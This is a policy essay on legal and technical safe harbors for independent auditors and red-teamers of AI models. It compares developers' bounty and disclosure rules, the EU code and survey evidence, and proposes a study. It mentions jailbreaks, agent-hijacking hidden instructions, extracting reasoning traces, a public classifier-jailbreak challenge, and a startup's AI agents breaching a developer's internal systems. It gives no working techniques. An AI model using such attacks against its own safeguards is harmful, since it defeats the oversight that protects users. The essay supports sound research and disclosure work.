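Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to separate researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. In the first, developers let universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets access. Each organization receives API keys, approves its own researchers, and is responsible for any misuse of the keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American program that gives researchers computing power and other resources.

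In the second, the developer keeps control of access but has to handle suspensions fairly. Before starting, researchers register their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden subjects they plan to test. If the system flags an account, the developer checks whether it belongs to a recognized institution, whether the requests match the plan, and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. If the developer still has concerns, it can suspend the account but must explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

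Thirty days is a long time for an audit because the product could change before an auditor wins her appeal. Fable 5, for example, came back with a new classifier after less than three weeks offline.

The auditor's university could hold the registration and release it only if the developer flagged the account, which would keep the developer from recognizing the test in advance. Longpre and colleagues don't propose this, but it would fit their first method, in which the university vouches for its researchers.

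### The 2025 sequel

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits may still struggle to get a flaw fixed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and researchers at more than a dozen institutions, addresses both problems. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the paper's three proposals.

The first proposal is a standard form for reporting flaws, with good-faith rules on avoiding harm, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. The form asks for details that help others reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is. The second proposal repeats the call for legal and technical safe harbors. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse that would pass reports between companies and track how developers responded. Companies would share reports because a flaw in one company's model often affects others, which train similar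 models on similar data.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) present FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report into a file for many recipients, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the systems collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI requires only six answers, with up to 30 fields for people who want to give more detail. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports from it.

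FLARE-AI would work better for reporting jailbreaks than for reporting bias. An auditor can demonstrate a jailbreak with one prompt, but she would have to attach her dataset to show that a chatbot gives women worse advice on average. Reporting is also risky, because an auditor who sends a jailbreak to ten companies may be telling all ten that she broke their terms, and FLARE-AI can't stop them from acting on that information.

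### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. It resembles the legal promise in the 2024 proposal but doesn't include the technical one.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", while the 2022 Justice Department policy covers only security flaws. HackerOne's broader wording should cover jailbreaks and biased answers. It can also cover an audit that finds nothing, since the flaw need only be potential.

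The researcher must use the findings primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or "those who use" it. That wording covers a patient who asks a chatbot for advice, but it less clearly covers a job applicant whom an employer screens with AI, because the employer is the user and the applicant may never touch the system. An auditor could argue that exposing discrimination makes the system itself safer, but the statement would be better if it also named people affected by the system.

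A company that adopts the safe harbor exempts the research "on a limited basis" from terms that would interfere with it. It promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for getting past technical safeguards. If someone else takes legal action, the company will, on request, make known that the research was in good faith. It doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. She could argue that the company can't suspend her under a term it has waived, but an automated system might suspend her for suspicious traffic without relying on that term.

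The promises apply to research "reported to us while this program is active". An auditor who published her findings without telling the company might have no protection, so she should report even an audit that found no bias. A slow audit might also lose protection, because the company could end the program before she reports.

The statement's examples of conduct that may not be in good faith include withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and training or duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". This last exclusion is narrower than many anti-distillation clauses because it depends on the researcher's purpose. She should be safe if she builds a model that mimics another to explain a loan score, or a classifier for biased answers, but she might not be if she releases a corrected chatbot to the public. The statement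 also can't protect her from other companies, which matters if the product she tests is built on another company's model.

HackerOne's safe harbor statement doesn't specify who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In separate guidance, HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone, that the two sides should refer to best practices if they disagree, and that companies shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. These are good rules, but HackerOne wrote them mainly about security research and left them out of the statement that companies adopt.

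HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor. Readers could easily mistake the announcement's list of organizations that trust HackerOne, which includes Anthropic, General Motors and the US Defense Department, for a list of adopters. New programs get HackerOne's security safe harbor by default but must opt in to the AI one. According to HackerOne, opting in doesn't change which systems a program covers, so an AI safe harbor badge on a company's page doesn't prove that outsiders may test its main model.

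### What the four companies offer

The table compares the published policies of four developers. The entries for Google and Meta rely largely on the 2024 review by Longpre and colleagues, and either company may have changed its rules since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Bounty and safe harbor | Bounty and safe harbor | Bounty; no safe harbor found in 2024 | Bounty and safe harbor |
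| Safety flaws | Bounty for some; legal protection for academic safety research added in 2024 | Outside the main bounty; accepts reports by email | AI bounty, started in 2025, leaves out jailbreaks | Covered leaks of training data in 2024, but not harmful answers |
| Bias | Unclear | Outside the main bounty | No stated protection | No stated protection |
| Account protection | Appeals, but no promise to researchers | Appeals, but no promise to researchers | No stated promise | No stated promise |
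| Exemption from anti-distillation terms | None for research in general | Only with permission | None stated | None stated; Llama licenses since 3.1 allow training on outputs under conditions |
| Freedom to publish | After authorization, with a 90-day target in 2023 | After written confirmation, with no deadline | Asks for time to fix the flaw first | Asks for time to fix the flaw first |

OpenAI's offer is the broadest of the four. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty that pays for some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, including hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, harmful actions by agents, and ways to evade account bans. The hijacking must work at least half the time, so an attack that succeeds once in five attempts wouldn't qualify, even though a criminal could repeat it until it worked.

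The program also rewards people who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, so an outsider can earn money by reporting a way to extract reasoning traces. OpenAI's terms still forbid using a jailbreak to collect those traces for an honesty audit. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "discrete remediation steps", which a bias spread over thousands of answers rarely has.

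SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when the security program began, researchers had to keep flaws secret until OpenAI authorized publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. It isn't clear that these rules bind an academic who never enters the bounty. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply.

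Anthropic's published safe harbor is for people who test its servers and software. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. Its bug bounty policy of May 2026 also puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. Anthropic invites people to report these by email, but the invitation doesn't include a promise not to sue. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for flaws in its classifiers, according to its page on voluntary commitments.

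Some of the bounty's rules would make an audit of model behavior impossible. Researchers must not retain any data they collect or use tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". An auditor needs to collect a large sample and keep a record of it, though the rules are sensible for someone who has found a way into a customer database. As in 2024, Anthropic alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. In May 2026, the program's HackerOne record didn't show that Anthropic had adopted the AI safe harbor.

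Other large companies also limit protection to security testing. IBM (2025) protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability", much as the Justice Department does. In 2024, Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack. This short, simple policy gave red-teamers clearer permission than most of the larger companies' policies.

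### Access programs

Developers can also let chosen researchers do things that the terms of use forbid for everyone else. OpenAI selects and commissions a network of outside red-teamers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Researchers can apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. OpenAI also offers vetted security professionals models that block less of their work, because its monitors can mistake defensive research for an attack.

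Access programs solve some practical problems better than a safe harbor does. For example, an approved security researcher doesn't have to argue afterwards that a suspicious request was legitimate. But the company can refuse or end access, while a safe harbor should protect anyone who follows the rules. That protection matters most to researchers planning studies that could embarrass the company.

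### Access that public authorities require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a stronger promise than any of these companies' policies. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

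Under that chapter, companies must generally have independent outside evaluators test a model for these risks. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

Once a model is on the market, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, any reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't train on their tests without permission. It promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal. It normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

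This combines both safe harbors with access to reasoning that ordinary customers never see. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and the code doesn't say how many are "adequate". Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission, but not a university acting on its own, the power to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to it through an API or its source code.

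American state law relies more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't give any evaluator a right to test a model, and its whistleblower protections are for employees. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach.

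The White House has instead obtained voluntary commitments. On December 3, 2026, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

### Why hired auditors don't replace independent ones

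A hired auditor may be able to read internal records, interview staff and test models before release, which people with ordinary accounts cannot do. Some important questions can only be answered with this kind of access. For example, an auditor who can see enforcement records could count how many researchers the company had suspended by mistake.

A company that hires an auditor can choose a different one the next year, and the contract limits what the auditor examines. An auditor hired to examine internal controls may have no reason to check whether a fraud filter works in Zulu, and a company can't commission a test for a problem that nobody there has thought of. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers found in released models, including jailbreaks in languages with little training data and ways to remove safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service.

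The contract may also let the company keep a damaging finding private. An independent auditor can publish her findings, so other researchers can check them. Those researchers can also check the hired auditor's public conclusions against the product people use, but only if they still have access to it.

### One audit under each arrangement

The medical bias audit with 147,000 questions is a useful test of these arrangements. The auditor uses no jailbreaks, invents all the patients, and publishes every question and answer so that others can check her work. The developer's systems could still suspend her account after 20,000 questions because the traffic looks like distillation.

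| Arrangement | Running the audit | After the suspension | Publishing the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, if adopted | Protected | She can appeal, and the company restores the account if it finds good faith | Allowed after a delay, usually up to 90 days; later training by others not addressed |
| HackerOne's text, if the developer adopts it and includes the model | Protected from a lawsuit if she reports the research | No promise to restore the account | Not addressed |
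| OpenAI | Probably protected if it counts as academic safety research | Ordinary appeal | Possible conflict with the rule against supplying outputs for training |
| Anthropic | Ordinary terms probably allow it, but no safe harbor covers it | Ordinary appeal | Possible conflict if Anthropic sees it as support for a competing model |
| Google and Meta | No stated protection | No stated promise to restore the account | No stated protection |
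| EU code | Probably outside the program, since bias isn't one of the four main risks | No retaliation, if the company had selected her | Delay normally limited to 30 business days, if the company had selected her |

A promise not to sue would help this auditor least, because the developer would have a weak case against her anyway. Her problem is the suspension, and only the 2024 proposal clearly includes a way for her to regain access. Even then, her sample would be incomplete while she waited.

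A researcher who tests the fraud filter in Zulu would benefit more from a legal promise because her work requires getting the model to produce harmful outputs. Both the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's text would protect her. OpenAI's protection for academic safety research might also cover her, but its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" makes that uncertain. The EU code may not protect her, because its four risks don't obviously include ordinary fraud.

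None of the companies' promises raises a spending cap either, so the audit could still take more than a year on an entry-level account. A good technical safe harbor would give registered researchers a higher cap so they could finish before the model changed.

The published dataset is a separate problem because a rival could train on it, though its repetitive answers would be of little use. A safe harbor could state that publishing evidence from an audit doesn't count as helping a competitor. A developer that won't accept this could ask the auditor to release the answers only to researchers who agree not to train a competing model, but critics of her findings would then need permission to check them.

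### The objections

Distillers could pose as researchers, and Anthropic says some already have. A promise not to sue adds little to this risk, because HackerOne's text lists training for a competing product as a likely sign of bad faith, and a lawsuit would rarely deter a company in a country where the developer can't enforce a judgment. Most of the risk comes from technical protection, which shields accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues propose separating honest researchers from impostors after the fact, but a distiller would keep the model's answers even if the company later closed the account.

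Giving universities traceable keys would help, provided each key has a limit. If 200 institutions could each collect 150,000 answers a year and distillers captured every account, the distillers would get 30 million answers, about a fifth of what Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July. That is still nearly twice the total in Anthropic's February accusations, so the limits would need monitoring. But the loss would be much smaller than under an open exemption. A university that lost control of its key could lose the right to approve researchers.

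**People will disagree about good faith.** They could easily disagree about how long a researcher should wait before publishing. Security researchers wait because criminals could use an unfixed flaw. Learning that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice doesn't help anyone break into a system, and patients who know about it can be more careful. If the developer needs six months to retrain the model, a secrecy rule that lasts until the fix would protect the developer's reputation while leaving patients unaware of the risk. A safe harbor could require a long delay for a working jailbreak and only a few days' notice for a finding about bias.

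An auditor can also have mixed motives. A professor may want to protect patients, get tenure and embarrass a company she dislikes. HackerOne's definition handles this fairly well. Its security version requires people to access a system "solely" for testing, but its AI version omits that word and requires only that they use the findings primarily for safety. Reviewers can judge that by what she did with the findings, without guessing how she feels about the company.

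**Developers would judge their own critics.** An independent reviewer could avoid this problem but is difficult to find. Longpre and colleagues want to involve NAIRR in reviews, but AI companies supply credits to that program. A university that approves researchers depends on the developer for its keys and is responsible for their misuse, so it may reject a risky project before the company has to. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers might choose only a few partners or leave out critical ones.

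Developers also reasonably object that outside review may require them to justify a suspension by explaining what their detectors flagged, which could help distillers evade detection. A company could instead show the evidence to a reviewer who promises to keep it confidential, and publish only the decision and the general reason for it. If the reviewer could also order the company to reopen the account, the company's opinion of the research would matter much less.

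## What evidence is there that safe harbors work?

A well-written safe harbor can still change nothing if researchers don't trust it or if they are avoiding a project because they lack money. If a safe harbor works, outsiders should do more research or study a wider range of problems, companies should fix flaws sooner, and fewer researchers should lose their accounts, all without a rise in abuse. Measuring these effects requires comparing the company with similar ones that made no such promise, or with its own record before the safe harbor.

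Comparing results before and after a safe harbor can easily mislead, because other things may change at the same time. If a developer adopts a safe harbor in January and receives twice as many reports by December, the increase may come from bounties it began paying that month or from researchers having better tools. Anthropic (2026) says that by November 2 it had used its models to find and report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. A search on that scale could hide the effect of any legal promise. It also complicates measures of repair speed, because Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of those flaws. In an update on the same work, Anthropic says that the volunteers and companies who maintain this software also receive large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

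No published study measures the effect of an AI safe harbor. There is more evidence from software security, but most of it is about researchers' fears, not about what happens when a company removes the cause of those fears.

### Surveys of security researchers

The most detailed figures come from Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*. They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey, and used the answers of 110 who said they studied vulnerabilities. About half had feared legal action over their work, and roughly a quarter of the 110 said the fear had stopped or changed a project. Twenty-two percent had received legal threats, but only two had been defendants in court.

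The survey also asked about five possible reasons for not studying a product. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had deterred them as to agree strongly with the other reasons, such as a lack of data or time. Thirty-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that legal concerns had led them not to study a product. Some had also withheld work they had already done, including one who wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade".

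The final sample includes only 8 percent of the people invited. People who had faced legal threats had more reason to answer, which would exaggerate the problem. But people who had given up security research entirely were less likely to be on the mailing lists, which would understate it.

Fear of legal action can also affect what researchers do after they find a flaw. In the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 survey report, 60 percent of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an interview study in which some researchers reported flaws through intermediaries and others withheld them from the public.

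If these answers are accurate, a credible promise not to sue should lead to some more research and reporting. The surveys don't measure how much, because they didn't follow anyone before and after a company made such a promise.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran an experiment in which two academics and two independent researchers, all with established reputations, each asked a share of 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, and 39 never replied. The other exchanges ended without a clear answer, often because the company wanted a phone call, which the experiment didn't allow.

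Of the 15 companies that gave permission, only two set no conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published findings. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20, not counting companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the experimenters ended. A safe harbor that covers everyone who follows its rules, without individual permission, might therefore help independent researchers most.

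Companies that already had a public disclosure policy were more likely to agree, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison was also lopsided, because academics wrote to 15 of the 18 companies with a policy. Those companies may have agreed because the request came from an academic.

Three other researchers had been willing to take part but withdrew. Two feared retribution from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which funded their projects. A promise not to sue wouldn't protect a researcher from losing a grant.

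### The copyright exemption and the federal order

The copyright exemption for security research could have provided a better test. The Librarian of Congress granted it in 2015 but delayed it for a year for everything except voting machines. A study could have compared research on voting machines with research on other devices during that year, although voting machines attract unusual attention before an election. No such study seems to exist. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that mentioning the DMCA in a request for permission made no significant difference to a company's answer, but that is weak evidence of what researchers do when they no longer need permission.

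In September 2020, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Each agency had to promise not to pursue legal action against people who tried in good faith to follow the policy. By the end of 2022, researchers had reported about 1,300 valid flaws through a platform that CISA runs for many of the agencies, and the agencies had fixed more than 80 percent of them.

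The order didn't require agencies to pay for reports, so the effect of bounties is easier to separate from its results than from those of most company programs. But it introduced the legal promise at the same time as a place to send reports and a duty to deal with them. Before 2020, a researcher who found a flaw in an agency's website often had nobody to tell, so a working email address may have helped more than the legal promise.

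The order also let agencies add their systems gradually over two years. Comparing systems added early with those added late could separate the order's effect from that of growing public interest in security. CISA's totals don't include that comparison, and even a study that did would measure the combined effect of the order's requirements rather than the safe harbor alone.

Company programs are harder to interpret because many combine rewards with legal terms. A bounty pays for a report but doesn't necessarily protect the person who sends it. Tripwire published a preview of a survey that examined the legal terms of dozens of bounty programs and questioned whether they were true safe harbors. The sponsors and platforms write the terms, and researchers can only accept or decline them. A study that counted every bounty as a safe harbor would misclassify some companies.

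### The evidence on AI

Evidence about AI evaluators is much thinner. Longpre and colleagues have only informal evidence of a chilling effect. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that there is a risk "when people are reluctant to do testing of AI systems", but the article gives no figures. The study of hidden reasoning that left out closed models because of providers' restrictions is better evidence of lost research, but it is only one case.

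It is also hard to say how many developers have adopted protections since 2024. In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) called progress on that promise uneven, but it relied on the 2024 review of seven developers and didn't provide a new count.

HackerOne doesn't appear to have published how many companies have adopted its AI safe harbor. Technical safe harbors are even harder to study because none of the four large developers compared in the previous section promises to keep ordinary researchers' accounts open.

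Public scorecards don't show whether safe harbors work. Developers averaged about 40 points out of 100 on the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, down from 58 in 2024. Changes in the criteria and in the companies covered may explain part of the fall. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Both indexes combine outside testing with many other subjects, so a company could raise its overall score without letting any more independent researchers test its models.

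Safety bounties show that permission and money together can attract many testers. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by new classifiers. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and that four of them got past all eight levels. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes. The participants found real weaknesses, but Anthropic had chosen the forbidden questions they tried to get answered. No comparison group had permission without a prize, so we can't tell how much permission alone contributed.

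### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, Anthropic and a security startup called Cathedral publicly disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. The dispute concerned Anthropic's business systems rather than its models' behavior, but it is an example of how hard good faith can be to judge.

Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's now-disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft report in which Cathedral says its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

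Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Customers' conversations with Claude, the source code and the model weights were not exposed. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company "shut off their access the same day".

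Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practices for security research (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Under the May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty rules, which may have changed by October, researchers must not exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They must not access the content of any communications on Anthropic's systems except by accident, and must report any such access. Cathedral's draft describes Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, so someone, or one of the agents, presumably read enough to learn their subject. That could have been an accident or a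 reasonable way to prove the flaw was serious, but outsiders can't tell which without the access logs.

The rules also require researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Cathedral sells security tools, so it could gain customers by testing a famous target. One of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's earlier conflict with Anthropic. But Anthropic is the only judge of good faith under its rules, and it had an interest in making an embarrassing report look less credible.

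HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct beforehand. Its advice to rely on best practices in a disagreement wouldn't have settled the dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic, because Cathedral was already citing best practices and the two companies disagreed about the facts as well as the standard. To settle it, an independent reviewer would have needed Anthropic's logs and the records of Cathedral's agents.

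The findings were useful whether or not Cathedral followed the rules. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. He said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. None of these reports mentions a lawsuit or a threat of one, so the case doesn't show whether Anthropic's safe harbor would have protected Cathedral.

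### Why results from security may not transfer

Security researchers can often prove a flaw with one working attack, and the company can check its fix by repeating the attack. But many AI flaws are differences in rates. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot gives unsafe advice to 11 percent of women, and the developer retrains it to bring the rate down to 10.5 percent. A test would need about 60,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. The developer might also add a filter that catches the auditor's examples without changing how the model treats women in general. "Days until repair", a natural measure for software, may therefore have no clear meaning for these flaws.

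The number of reports is also a poor measure. A year-long bias audit might produce one report, while someone who finds ten versions of the same jailbreak in an afternoon could send ten.

AI auditors also get access differently from security researchers. The researchers in the 2017 experiment wanted to test products that anyone could buy, such as printers and smart home devices. A manufacturer can threaten to sue someone who owns one of its printers but usually can't take the printer back, so a promise not to sue removes much of the risk. The auditor of a hosted model depends on the developer for every answer, and the developer can cut off her access without taking legal action. The security surveys therefore support legal safe harbors for AI more than they support technical ones, which many auditors need most.

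A clean record in security research is weak evidence that protected AI accounts wouldn't be abused. Someone who tests a printer's security under a safe harbor doesn't usually collect material for building another printer, but an AI auditor's transcripts can be used to train another model. Protected accounts would therefore attract people who want to distill the model, even if they had no interest in finding flaws.

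### A study that developers could run

A developer could test a technical safe harbor by introducing it in stages. Suppose 150 research groups apply for protected accounts, and a lottery gives 75 of them protection immediately and the other 75 a year later. Both halves get the same credits and spending caps from the start, and neither gets a bounty, so only the protection differs. A new model or tighter classifiers introduced during the year would affect both halves.

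If 20 percent of unprotected groups lost an account during the year and protection cut this to 5 percent, the study would need about 73 groups in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One developer might struggle to find that many, but several could pool their results. Suspensions may be much rarer than 20 percent, and the study would then need more groups or have to count blocked requests and lost working days as well.

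Before the lottery, each group would submit a list of the projects it wanted to do, including those it currently considered too risky. The study could then compare how many of the risky projects each half completed. The lists would partly make up for the fact that abandoned research rarely leaves a record, but the study would still miss people too wary to apply.

| Outcome | What to measure | What could mislead |
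|---|---|---|
| Research | Share of planned projects completed, especially risky ones | Counting only published papers, which can take more than a year |
| Suspensions | Days without access and results of appeals | Staff going easy on the waiting groups because they know about the study |
| Repair | Failure rate on fresh questions six months after a report | A filter that blocks only the reported examples |
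| Abuse | Outputs used outside the research plan | Abuse that nobody detects |

The study would be better at measuring benefits than at ruling out abuse. Even if none of the 75 protected groups misused its account, the true rate of misuse could be as high as about 4 percent, by the rule of three.

Someone other than the developer should run the lottery, hold the research plans and judge suspected abuse without knowing which groups had protection. The developer would have to provide its suspension logs and agree in advance to publication of the results, even if they were embarrassing.

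Researchers could start by repeating the 2017 permission experiment on AI developers. An academic and an independent researcher could each ask a few dozen companies for permission to test whether a fraud filter works in Zulu, then record which companies replied, how long they took and what conditions they set. The sample would be too small to detect subtle differences, but the experiment would take only a few months and wouldn't need the developers' cooperation.
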